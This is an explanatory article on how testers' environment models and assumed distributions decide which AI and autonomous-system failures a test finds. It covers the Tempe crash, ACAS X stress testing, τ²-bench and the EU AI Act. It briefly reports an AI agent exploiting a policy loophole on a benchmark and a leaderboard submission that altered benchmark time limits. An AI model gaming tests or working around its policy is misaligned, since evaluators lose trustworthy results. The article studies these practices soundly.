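# Who specifies the environment model that defines a plausible failure in AI testing

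## What is an environment model, and what makes a failure plausible?

An environment model is a tester's set of assumptions about everything outside an AI system during a test, including the people who use the system, what they type, the tools it calls, the surroundings it works in, and how likely each of these is. Every test has one, even if nobody writes it down. For example, a tester who writes fifty sample questions for a chatbot assumes that people will ask about those subjects, in that language and at about that length.

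Engineers who check hardware and software by mathematical proof were using the term "environment model" before today's chatbots existed. According to *Sciduction* (2012), they must supply a description of the system, a description of its environment, and the property the system should have before a check can begin. The yes-or-no result applies only to that system in that environment, and an error in the description of the environment can hide a real bug. An accurate description can also take a long time to write. For questions of timing and power use, engineers can spend several months describing a fairly simple microcontroller. Customers are harder to describe because they can change their minds halfway through a request.

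### The parts of a test

Suppose an online shop wants to know whether its refund agent is ready for release. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools over several steps. The system under test is the agent, including the program that feeds the model inputs and carries out its tool calls. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent always exercises the model and this program together. Everything outside the agent is the environment: the customer, the order database, the payment system, and the written refund policy.

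The shop also needs a rule for what counts as a failure. Anthropic gives a sample for this kind of agent. To pass, the agent has to verify the customer's identity, refund no more than 100, send a confirmation and leave the ticket marked as resolved, all within ten turns, while another AI model grades it for empathy and clarity. The test is based on the final state of the database because an agent's claim that it has finished is weak evidence. Such rules can count a good solution as a failure. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking problem in τ2-bench, a public test of customer-service agents, because it found a loophole in the policy, and Anthropic thought its solution was better for the user than the expected one.

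*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews test methods for cars, aircraft and other software-controlled machines. It describes a test as a kind of contest in which an adversary introduces disturbances to try to make the system break its rule. A disturbance is a change in the input or the surroundings, such as noise on a sensor or, for the refund agent, a reworded request. Each disturbance has a probability, and together these probabilities make up the assumed distribution. They should reflect how often each disturbance occurs in real operation, and designers usually get them from real-world data or from experts, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024).

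Corso and colleagues hold the system and its environment fixed, so only disturbances can make one run end differently from another. If no permitted disturbance can cause a given failure, that failure will therefore never appear, however long the test runs.

### Users, messages and surroundings

For a chatbot or an agent, the environment model describes who the users are, what they send, and how the tools and surroundings behave.

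The refund agent may meet a customer who is asking on behalf of an elderly parent and does not have the order number. Any estimate of how common such customers are is an assumption about users. The same customer might write "it never came, sort it out" without naming a product, then ask three messages later for the money instead of a replacement. That is an assumption about what users send. The order database may also time out, or the policy file may be last year's. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the outdated policy file to show how much an agent's surroundings can matter. An agent that reads the file may approve a refund that the current rules forbid, and the payment cannot be reversed.

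The layers are easy to confuse, especially the first two. The message "Close the account and send the balance to my new card" could be a routine request from the account holder, or it could come from a former partner who still knows the password and is trying to steal the money. A tester who collects only messages will record these two cases as one.

Researchers who test agents mostly distinguish between problems that come from the user and problems that come from the tools. *Learning to Act under Noise* (2026) separates vague and shifting requests from tools that return incomplete, outdated or wrong results, and warns that a small tool error often affects the agent's later decisions. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) puts changes to the task and faults in the infrastructure on separate scales, so that a tester can increase one without the other.

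Xu and colleagues use a finer breakdown, altering one of four things at a time: the user's request, the written procedures, the context carried over from earlier interaction, or the description of the tools. Each change removes something, adds something irrelevant or inserts something false. The scores of ten current AI models fell by an average of 21.8% on one set of tasks and 26.4% on another. Changes to the procedures lowered scores most on work from banking, consulting and law, while missing information in the user's request did so on tasks that run across many software applications.

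Those four targets don't include the user, but the test still depends on how the user behaves. When Xu and colleagues delete a number that the task needs, the agent can recover only by asking for it, and a stand-in for the user then supplies it. The test therefore assumes that the user knows the number and will give it when asked, but many customers wouldn't know it or wouldn't give it.

### Frequent, foreseeable or reachable

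A failure is plausible if, under the environment model, it is likely enough or foreseeable enough to report. People use "plausible" in at least three ways and often switch between them without noticing.

Sometimes they mean that the failure is frequent in normal use. Its frequency can be counted or calculated from the assumed distribution, and it depends on scale. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a million will happen about once a day at a company that handles a million conversations a day.

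Sometimes people call a failure plausible to mean that a careful designer would have foreseen it. That judgment depends on what someone who knew the setting would have expected beforehand, and doesn't require counting how often such failures happen. Reasonable people can disagree about it, particularly after an accident, when almost everything looks foreseeable.

Sometimes people call a failure plausible only because a person who tries can find at least one way to cause it. This standard is very permissive unless somebody limits what that person may try. For example, if a test lets the other drivers on a road do whatever they like, they can always cause a collision, so no car would pass.

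Suppose the refund agent pays out whenever a customer pastes in a forged note from a supervisor. A year of conversations with honest customers might not contain a single instance, so the failure is implausible if judged by frequency. But a fraudster might find it in an afternoon, and anyone who has worked at a refund desk would have expected it.

Corso and colleagues describe an adversary that may pick any disturbance in the permitted set, however unlikely, so a failure can be reachable in their scheme without being frequent. Falsification, their term for searching for any failure at all, can ignore the probabilities of disturbances, but finding the most likely failure or estimating how often the system fails requires them. Their mathematics does not represent foreseeability, which is a judgment about the designer that accident investigators routinely make.

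### The Tempe crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with a human operator in the driver's seat. The main account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States.

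The software logged no sensor failure. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
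| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and other | Switching between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully on its path |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its type. A vehicle in a lane got the goal of driving along that lane. An object of type "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also got no goal, but the software could still have predicted a crossing from a pedestrian's speed, though only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking across the road as a new object that had not moved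 yet.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in the delay because it feared the car would react violently to false alarms, and it relied on the operator to step in during that second. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors, so the software's blind spot does not fully explain the crash. But the software's failure and the operator's both involved assumptions about the world outside the software, namely that pedestrians cross at crosswalks and that the person in the driver's seat is watching the road.

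The NTSB states that "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". It also reports that Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers, using motorized dummies on a closed course. Operators also encountered jaywalkers on the road, "routinely" according to one passage of the report and "occasionally" according to another. The investigators concluded that midblock crossing "should be an anticipated safety risk" in a city and that Uber had not managed it adequately.

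All of that concerns the design and the company. It is a reasonable inference that Uber's tests of the software lacked the case too, because people who write test scenarios tend to start from the situations the designers had in mind, and a scenario with a jaywalker has no obvious pass mark if the software has no intended response to one. The inference is safest for scripted and simulated tests. Tests on public roads did encounter jaywalkers, but they may have lacked a rule that counted a poor response as a failure. Operators could tag odd behavior by the software on a tablet, but the NTSB's example of such behavior is a wrong reaction to a situation that the software should have been able to handle, and a jaywalker was arguably not such a situation.

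Adding the case was not hard once somebody had a reason to do it. Uber made midblock crossing a possible goal for pedestrians and stopped discarding their past positions. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through the newer software and reported that the car would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. Volvo simulated its own factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off during automated driving. The car missed the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her speed and angle, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulation had its own environment model, which assumed perfect sensors and a pedestrian walking in a straight line at a constant speed.

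A designer going by local crash records could have judged the crash implausible beforehand, because no pedestrian had been hurt on that stretch in ten years. A count after the crash found 66 pedestrians in a day near the site, against about 16,800 northbound vehicles. Judged by foreseeability, the crash was plausible. The NTSB said so afterwards, but the median already had four signs telling people not to cross there, and cities seldom put up signs against things that nobody does. The failure took no skill to reach, yet even an adversarial search could have missed it. Corso and colleagues mention driving tests that penalize the adversary when other road users break traffic rules. The same penalty applied to pedestrians would have steered the search away from this crossing, which was illegal under Arizona law.

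### Where an environment model comes from

A tester can obtain an environment model in four ways, alone or in combination.

- Somebody writes it by hand, as users of *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for testing AI-based systems, do when they specify where the objects in a scene may be and how they move.
- Somebody takes it from records of past use, for instance by turning the failures that customers report into test cases, as Anthropic recommends.
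- Somebody simulates it, which for a conversational agent often means a simulated user, that is, a language model with instructions to play the customer.
- Somebody searches for it adversarially, letting a program or a hostile tester hunt for inputs that make the system fail, within limits that a person still has to set.

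## How does the assumed distribution decide which failures a test finds?

Let x be one complete set of disturbances, such as everything unusual about a single conversation with the refund agent, and let p(x) be its probability under the assumed distribution. Let f(x) be 1 if the system under test fails when x happens, and 0 otherwise. The system determines f and the tester's assumptions determine p, so every test result depends on both.

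### The formulas

The failure probability, usually written μ, adds up the probabilities of all the x that cause a failure:

μ = Σ p(x) f(x)

If x varies continuously, as wind speed does, an integral replaces the sum. Dividing each term by μ gives the distribution of failures, which describes what kind of failure to expect once one has occurred:

p(x | failure) = p(x) f(x) / μ

The most likely failure is the x with the highest p(x) among those with f(x) = 1. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) point out in *Discovery and Analysis of Rare High-Impact Failure Modes Using Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, that this failure is the peak of the distribution of failures.

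Suppose the refund agent handles only five kinds of conversation and always responds the same way to conversations of the same kind. The shop has estimated how common each kind is.

| Conversation | Assumed probability | What the agent does | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer gives full details | 80% | Handles it correctly | None |
| Customer has no order number | 15% | Handles it correctly | None |
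| Customer mixes up two orders | 4% | Refunds the wrong one | 80% |
| Payment system times out | 1% | Refunds twice | 20% |
| Customer pastes in a forged note from a supervisor | 0% | Pays the fraudster | None |

The failure probability is 5%, and the most likely failure is a refund for the wrong order. Suppose the shop's fraud team then persuades the testers that forged notes appear in 5% of conversations, and the testers reduce the assumed share of customers who give full details by five percentage points to compensate. The failure probability doubles to 10%, even though the agent hasn't changed. Forged notes become the most likely failure and account for half of all failures.

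### Why a probability of zero hides a failure

In the first version of the table, the forged note drops out of all the formulas because its probability is zero. Even if the shop multiplied each failure's probability by its cost, a million-dollar fraud would still contribute zero. More testing wouldn't help either. A failure with a probability of one in a million is much less of a problem, because a long enough test or a clever enough search can still find it.

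Testers usually give a case zero probability without writing it down, either by leaving the case out or by adding a rule for realism that excludes more than they intended. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, test a ship's collision-avoidance system by letting a learning algorithm steer other ships into its way. In earlier work of this kind, the other ships sometimes chased the tested ship or swerved in ways that no real crew would. The method that Sitorus and colleagues build on therefore requires each new waypoint to bring a ship closer to its destination. This rule prevents the chases, but it presumably also excludes a ship that turns back for a person overboard.

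### Two assistants that swap places

Probabilities above zero can decide which of two systems looks better. Assistant A fails 1% of the time with users who give full information and 20% of the time with users who don't. Assistant B fails 4% of the time with the first group and 8% with the second. If s is the share of users who leave something out, the overall failure rates in percent are:

A: 1 × (1 − s) + 20 × s = 1 + 19s

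B: 4 × (1 − s) + 8 × s = 4 + 4s

| Share of users who leave something out | A fails | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 1.95% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 10.5% | 6.0% |

The two are equal when 1 + 19s = 4 + 4s, or s = 20%. A is better below that, and B is better above it.

Staff who write test questions usually know what information an assistant needs, so their questions tend to include it. A test with s close to zero would make A look four times as reliable as B and would almost completely hide A's 20% failure rate. Even at s = 5%, about half of A's failures come from users who left something out, so a developer reading through the failures would quickly notice the pattern.

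A tester who knows only that s is between 10% and 30% can report a range for each assistant (2.9% to 6.7% for A and 4.4% to 5.2% for B) but cannot rank them.

### The operational profile

Software engineers were writing down p(x) for ordinary programs decades ago. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, calls the result an operational profile and defines it as a quantitative description of how people will use a system. In later slides, Musa (1999) gives part of the profile for a product that forwards calls. An answered voice call with no pager involved has a probability of 0.18, the same call unanswered has 0.17, and a fax has 0.15.

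Musa recommended dividing testing among operations in proportion to how often customers use them. If the schedule slips and the company has to ship early, the most-used operations will at least have had the most testing. In *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for suppliers to the European Space Agency, Strigini and Littlewood (1997) similarly argue that random tests that follow the probabilities of real use tend to uncover the defects behind frequent failures first, so each hour of debugging improves the product more. Such tests also give a direct estimate of reliability, which Strigini and Littlewood say no other kind of testing can provide.

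When tests are sampled in proportion to expected use, rare operations get very little testing. An operation with a probability of 0.0001 comes up about once in ten thousand tests, however much damage it could do. A background paper in the National Academies' *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1999) says a description of use must cover infrequent and exceptional uses as well as common ones. Including a rare case gives it a nonzero probability, but tests will still seldom include it.

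A profile can also be wrong about the common cases. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a large industrial system whose engineers based their tests on an operational profile. In a beta test with outside users, the system's reliability differed from what the engineers expected. They attributed the difference to the profile, because the beta users' mix of operations was not the one the testers had assumed.

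### Adaptive stress testing

Drawing tests at random is impractical when failures are extremely rare. In Lipkis and Agogino's simplified runway example, the failure probability is about 4 in 10 trillion, so a tester would need roughly 2.5 trillion random runs to expect a single failure.

Adaptive stress testing replaces the random draws with a learning algorithm that plays the adversary. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the full account. A search goes like this:

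1. The simulator sets up a starting situation, such as two aircraft on converging paths.
2. At each time step the learner picks a disturbance, for example a turn by one of the pilots. The system under test responds, and the simulator moves on to the next step.
3. The learner receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability as a reward. The logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative, and it falls as the probability does, so an unlikely disturbance costs more than a likely one.
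4. If the run ends in a failure, the learner gets a bonus. If it ends safely, the learner gets a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from a failure.
5. The learner repeats this thousands of times, returns more often to choices that paid off, and finally reports the run with the highest total reward.

The learner's score uses logarithms because adding them is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Two independent disturbances with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.01 carry penalties of 2.3 and 4.6, and the total of 6.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.001. As long as failing always scores higher than not failing, the most likely path to a failure has the highest possible score. A disturbance with a probability of zero has a logarithm of minus infinity, which no bonus can offset.

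Lee and colleagues' reward does not account for how severe a failure is. Once the learner has found one failure, it searches only for a more likely one. A mild failure therefore scores higher than a catastrophic one that is slightly less likely.

Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, argue that the most likely failure is worth knowing because its probability is an upper limit for every other failure. That limit applies to each failure individually, but their combined probability can be far larger. A thousand other failures, each half as likely as the top one, would together be 500 times as likely. Koren and colleagues also warn that the search can get stuck on a failure that is the most likely only among similar ones, and that the method needs an accurate description of everyone in the scenario.

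### The aircraft study

Lee and colleagues tried the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

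A search of 100 two-aircraft encounters found a near collision in 18. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, random simulation found none. In one near collision, the two aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction to climb. The pilot then started climbing from below the other aircraft, and the two nearly collided 36 seconds into the encounter.

The figure of 18 in 100 is not a collision rate, because the starting positions were likely to lead to trouble and an adversary chose the maneuvers. In later work on a version of ACAS X for small drones, Lipkis and Agogino report an adversary that produced a failure in 97% of runs. That percentage reflects the adversary's effectiveness much more than the risk to a drone.

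The probabilities for the two-aircraft encounters came from radar data described in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008). For this FAA-sponsored project, the researchers collected about 24 million flight hours of tracks from more than 120 radars across the United States between December 2007 and August 2008. They identified the hundreds of thousands of occasions on which two aircraft came too close, then counted how often each altitude band, airspeed, turn rate and approach angle occurred and which values tended to occur together. These correlations matter because few aircraft climb steeply and turn tightly at the same time, and a program that drew the two rates separately would produce many that did.

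Kochenderfer and colleagues counted only encounters between two aircraft. They excluded everything below 1,000 feet and encounters that looked intentional, such as military exercises, formation flights and approaches to parallel runways. A flaw that appears only on parallel approaches would therefore be hard to find with these probabilities. The researchers also stress that the data describe the traffic of those nine months, which was almost entirely aircraft with pilots on board, and that anyone using them for drones should take special care. Airspace Encounter Models' *Technical Documentation* lists a second version from May 2018.

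Lee and colleagues took the starting positions and the pilots' ordinary maneuvers from this work. They also assumed that sensors had no noise and that pilots always obeyed instructions, five seconds after the first and three seconds after any later one, a pattern taken from an international aviation standard. Because this gave zero probability to a pilot ignoring an instruction, the search could not find any failure that depends on a pilot ignoring ACAS X. Yet in the report behind the encounter data, Kochenderfer and colleagues mention in passing that American pilots' response rate to TCAS instructions was "relatively low", which suggests that such pilots are fairly common.

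Other assumptions erred in the opposite direction. Some of the near collisions began when an aircraft in level flight suddenly dived or climbed toward another. Lee and colleagues think pilots do this even less often than the assumed probabilities imply, partly because the real system warns pilots about nearby traffic before it gives instructions. The simulator did not include those warnings.

Lee and colleagues had no radar statistics for encounters between three aircraft, so they placed the aircraft evenly around a circle, all heading for the center. The search found near collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of them, all three aircraft received conflicting messages from one another, and the system instructed them to follow the same climb rate, so they approached each other without separating vertically. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it. None of the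 25 involved a high turn rate, which had contributed to failures with two aircraft. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the circular arrangement.

The choice of encounters also affects how much better ACAS X looks than TCAS. Lee and colleagues reproduce FAA figures that compare the same versions of the two systems on different sets of simulated encounters.

| Set of encounters | Number of encounters | Near collisions per 100,000 with TCAS | With ACAS X | Reduction |
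|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM (the radar-based set) | 5,956,128 | 21.8 | 17.4 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 43.6 | 36.3 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4,106 | 1,873 | 54% |

TCAS fails almost 190 times as often in the last set as in the first. ACAS X is safer than TCAS in all three sets, so this ranking is much more robust than the ranking of the two assistants, but the improvement could be reported as 17% or 54%, depending on the set.

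ACAS X is safer than TCAS overall, but not in every encounter. Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting situations for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS did not, and found them in ten. When they searched for the reverse, they found cases in 22. ACAS X tends to warn later, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves pilots less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common fast climbs and descents are, so the assumed distribution matters to the design as well as to the test.

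### Importance sampling

Adaptive stress testing finds a likely failure without giving the failure probability. Importance sampling is a way to estimate that probability from a test that deliberately makes trouble more common than it is. The tester draws disturbances from a second distribution, q(x), which favors those likely to cause failures, and then multiplies each failure by p(x)/q(x) to correct for the exaggeration. With n runs, the estimate is:

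μ ≈ (1/n) Σ f(x) p(x)/q(x)

Suppose the payment system times out in 1% of conversations, and the refund agent sometimes pays twice after a timeout. The shop runs 1,000 test conversations and makes the payment system time out in half of them. The agent makes 100 double refunds, all after timeouts. Timeouts were 50 times as common in the test as in the assumed distribution, so each double refund counts as one fiftieth of a failure, and the estimated failure rate is 2 in 1,000, or 0.2%.

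In their runway example, Lipkis and Agogino trained an adversary and built q(x) from its behavior. Ten million runs gave an estimated failure probability of 3.3 in 10 trillion, compared with the exact value of 4.0 in 10 trillion. This is a good estimate for a failure that random testing would almost never find.

The method saves time, but its estimate will still be wrong if the assumed p(x) is wrong, because p(x) is still in the formula. If timeouts really occur in 3% of conversations, the shop's estimate should have been 0.6%. The shop could correct the figure without running new tests by changing the weights on the runs it already has.

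### A truck and a sensor requirement

Sometimes nobody has counted the disturbances, and counting them would be expensive. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, when they worked with Torc Robotics to test the driving software of a commercial automated truck. In their simulation, another vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the test adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Real sensor errors have complicated, lopsided distributions that vary with the hardware, so Warner and colleagues took p(x) from a requirement on how accurate the truck's position estimates have to be.

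They used a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation that grows with distance:

Forward or backward error: 0.02 × distance ahead + 1

Sideways error: 0.00625 × sideways distance + 0.2

If the distances are in meters, as they appear to be, the forward error has a standard deviation of 2 meters for a vehicle 50 meters ahead and 4 meters for one 150 meters ahead. Warner and colleagues treat these values as upper bounds. A sensor that meets the requirement should make errors no larger than this, so a truck with one should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests.

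The probability of a crash depends heavily on those standard deviations. Suppose, to simplify, that the truck crashes whenever it places the other vehicle more than 6 meters too far ahead. If the standard deviation is 2 meters, a normally distributed error exceeds 6 meters, or 3 standard deviations, 0.135% of the time. If the tester assumes 4 meters instead, 6 meters is 1.5 standard deviations, and the probability rises to 6.7%, about fifty times as high. If the tester assumes 1 meter, the probability drops to about one in a billion.

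The most likely failure is the same in all three cases, an error just over 6 meters. It would change if the tester doubled the forward errors but not the sideways ones, because crashes caused by forward errors would become more likely relative to the rest. A search for the most likely failure is therefore less sensitive to the overall amount of noise than an estimate of the failure probability is, but it is still sensitive to the proportions of forward and sideways noise.

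With errors drawn at random from the assumed distribution, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 runs. That makes a collision rate above about 0.15% unlikely for this scenario and this p(x). A simple driving program often used as a baseline collided in 40% of its runs. Adaptive stress testing produced a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but this percentage, too, mostly reflects the adversary. When Warner and colleagues raised the penalty for a run without a collision from 500 to 10,000 while tuning the method, the share of runs with a collision rose from 45% to 96%.

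Warner and colleagues also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which trains a generative AI model to produce varied error patterns that end in collisions. It tries to sample the whole distribution of failures, whereas adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely one. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but these were more varied and, under p(x), far more likely than the ones from adaptive stress testing, which kept returning to similar patterns. Adaptive stress testing had evidently stopped well short of the most likely failure. In four of the nine collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues blame the other five on the planning software.

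The claim that the requirement gives an upper bound is convincing for the size of the errors but less so for their pattern over time. The simulation scores each moment's error separately, so it treats a long run of errors to the same side as extremely improbable. A slightly misaligned real sensor could produce such a run while still meeting the accuracy requirement. Warner and colleagues found that a collision in their scenario requires errors with a leftward bias, so a misaligned sensor might cause such collisions much more often than p(x) implies. They have not yet compared their simulated errors with those of a real truck.

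## Who chooses the environment model today?

Warner and colleagues took the truck's assumed distribution from a sensor requirement, so whoever wrote that requirement also decided how likely each crash would look. Chatbots and agents seldom have such a requirement. Instead, several parties each choose part of the environment model and take the rest as given.

| Party | What it decides | What it leaves to others |
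|---|---|---|
| Benchmark author | The tasks, tools and policies, the customer's script and the pass mark | Often, which language model plays the customer |
| Developer, or the company that deploys the system | Its internal tests, and the settings behind the scores it publishes | The tasks, when it uses a public benchmark |
| Outside evaluator | Which scenarios to run and which tasks to discard | How much access it gets, and often the tasks too |
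| Regulator | Which kinds of use and misuse a company must consider | Most of the numbers |

### Benchmark authors

Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents, publishes τ²-bench, the test in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole. *τ-Bench*, the code repository for the current version, covers several kinds of business, including an airline and a phone company. Each comes with a policy the agent must follow, a set of tools and a list of tasks.

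A task includes a script for the simulated user. In one script from the original version, a customer wants to change her latest reservation so that she flies to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the agent can't do that, she wants it to cancel and rebook. The script also tells the simulated user to be concise. The author has thus assumed a customer with a single aim, a fallback and no tendency to ramble. Authors can also limit what the customer can do. *τ²-Bench* ties the simulated user's actions to the state of the simulated surroundings, so that they stay consistent with what is possible there.

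The scripts have no probabilities attached. The benchmark reports a success rate over all the tasks in a domain, so the assumed distribution is in effect the mix of tasks the author happened to write. If three of fifty airline tasks involve a customer who misremembers something, such customers make up 6% of the test, whatever their share of real callers.

### What a leaderboard entrant may change

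Sierra also runs a public leaderboard for the benchmark. MLT-OSS's *τ²-Bench*, a copy of the repository from version 0.2.0, contains the rules for entering. An entrant has to run every task in the retail, airline and telecom domains with the same agent and settings throughout. The same language model must play the customer in all three domains, but the rules don't require a particular one. The entrant picks it with a command-line option.

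The sample commands in both versions of the repository use GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to simulate the customer. The official leaderboard typically uses it too, according to EvalScope's *tau2 bench*, a guide to running the test with another toolkit. GPT-4.1 is therefore the usual choice, though those rules would let an entrant replace it. The choice matters because in *UserProxyBench* (2026) the same agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 when only the simulated user changed.

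Sierra makes the choice easier to inspect. It announced in *τ-Bench leaderboard* that entries with complete recorded conversations would carry a "verified" mark, meaning that the reported result has been independently validated. Anyone can then read what the simulated customer wrote. But the mark applies to the agent's score with that customer, and the score can be genuine even if the customer is unusually helpful.

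Other benchmark authors keep more control. Terminal-Bench tests agents on computer tasks in isolated software environments, and its authors set the time limits. In September 2025, Terminal-Bench (2025) reported that a submission from the company OpenBlock Labs had seemed to qualify for first place until the benchmark's authors noticed that it had modified the limits. OpenBlock said it hadn't known this was against the rules and resubmitted. Terminal-Bench's *leaderboard integrity update* now defines cheating as altering the benchmark to the agent's advantage or giving the agent information about specific tasks. A simulated user is much harder to standardize than a time limit, but a benchmark author could do it by naming one language model and its settings and rejecting entries that use anything else.

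### Developers and the companies that deploy their models

Two companies usually build an AI refund agent. One trains the model, and the other, the shop, connects it to an order database and writes the refund policy. The company that trains the model chooses its pre-release tests without knowing that the shop's policy file is a year old. The shop can test how the agent handles the year-old file, but it can't change how the model was trained.

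Both companies choose their internal tests unless a law or contract restricts the choice. They also choose how much to tell the public about them. When Sierra introduced its leaderboard, it complained that companies often publish results without sharing the prompts, the experimental setup or the computing budget. Without the setup, a reader can't tell what kind of customer the agent faced.

Their other advantage is production traffic, the conversations and tasks that real users bring to a released system. The ranking of the two assistants in the earlier example depended on what share of users leave something out. A company with a year of conversations can estimate that share. A benchmark author or outside evaluator without access to those conversations has to guess.

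### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can write its own scenarios, but writing good ones takes time, so many start from existing tasks. Inspect Evals, a collection of AI tests on the UK Government BEIS site, takes its τ²-bench tasks from the benchmark's repository. Users can substitute a different task file, but otherwise their tests use the simulated customers and policies that Sierra wrote for the benchmark.

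Evaluators can also remove tasks. *Benchmark*, a page on Princeton University's HAL leaderboard, reports known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench, such as wrong answer keys, contradictory policies and ambiguous descriptions. HAL therefore offers a version with only the other 26. Sierra has since made more than 75 fixes across the airline, retail and banking tasks. Some deleted constraints that no agent could have satisfied, and others added instructions for the simulated user to follow when its first request failed.

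Discarding faulty tasks improves the grading but also changes the mix of tasks. If difficult customers are more common among the 24 discarded tasks than among the 26 kept, the cleaned-up test has easier customers than the original. Restoring the balance would require reweighting the remaining tasks or replacing the discarded ones.

Outside evaluators who need more than a public interface depend on the company for access, and the company may also be paying them. Hiring them doesn't by itself settle who picks the test conditions or whether they may see production traffic.

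### What the EU AI Act leaves to the provider

The European Union's AI Act gives much of the choice to the provider, the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. *Article 3* of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use the provider intends, including the context and conditions of use described in the provider's instructions, technical documentation and promotional material.

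Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applicants, and in the instructions it limits the program to office jobs and applications in English. This excludes most of the world's job applicants from the intended purpose. But if the company promises good results "for any vacancy" in its brochure, that promise also counts, and the intended purpose becomes wider.

The Act limits the provider's freedom with a second term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse". This is use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behavior or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. Misuse doesn't require bad intent. If half the candidates for a job in Warsaw apply in Polish and the employer runs their applications through the program, the employer is misusing it, and a provider that sells in Poland should probably have foreseen this.

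The European Commission's *Article 9*, the current text on risk management, applies both terms to high-risk systems. These are mainly AI systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and education, or in products that already need safety checks. An ordinary refund agent would probably not be one. The provider must identify the system's known and foreseeable risks in its intended use, then estimate and evaluate the risks that may emerge in that use and under foreseeable misuse. It must also consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

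The paragraphs on testing are narrower. They require tests to show that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, but they don't mention misuse, which appears in the step on evaluating risks. The argument that a provider can therefore assess misuse on paper and test only the intended use seems weak, because testing must also identify the most appropriate measures against risk, and it is hard to know whether a measure against misuse works without trying some misuse. The Act doesn't specify how much misuse a test should include.

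Article 9 requires the provider to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that are defined in advance and appropriate to the intended purpose, but it sets no threshold itself. Whether a system meets a threshold depends on the assumed distribution. If the refund agent were allowed to fail in at most 8% of conversations, it would pass with the shop's first set of probabilities, which gave a failure rate of 5%, and fail with the second, which gave 10%. Article 9 names no one other than the provider to choose the distribution.

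The Act comes closer to requiring a written environment model when a provider tests with real people outside the laboratory. The provider must then have a plan that describes, among other things, the geographical area, population and period of the test. But Article 9 makes such testing optional, and it does not require a provider that tests entirely in simulation to describe its simulated population.

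### Which of these duties apply now

The Article 9 duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026, citing delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that are supposed to check compliance. Those standards are the most likely place for detailed test conditions to appear. Until they exist, providers have only Article 9's general wording to work from.

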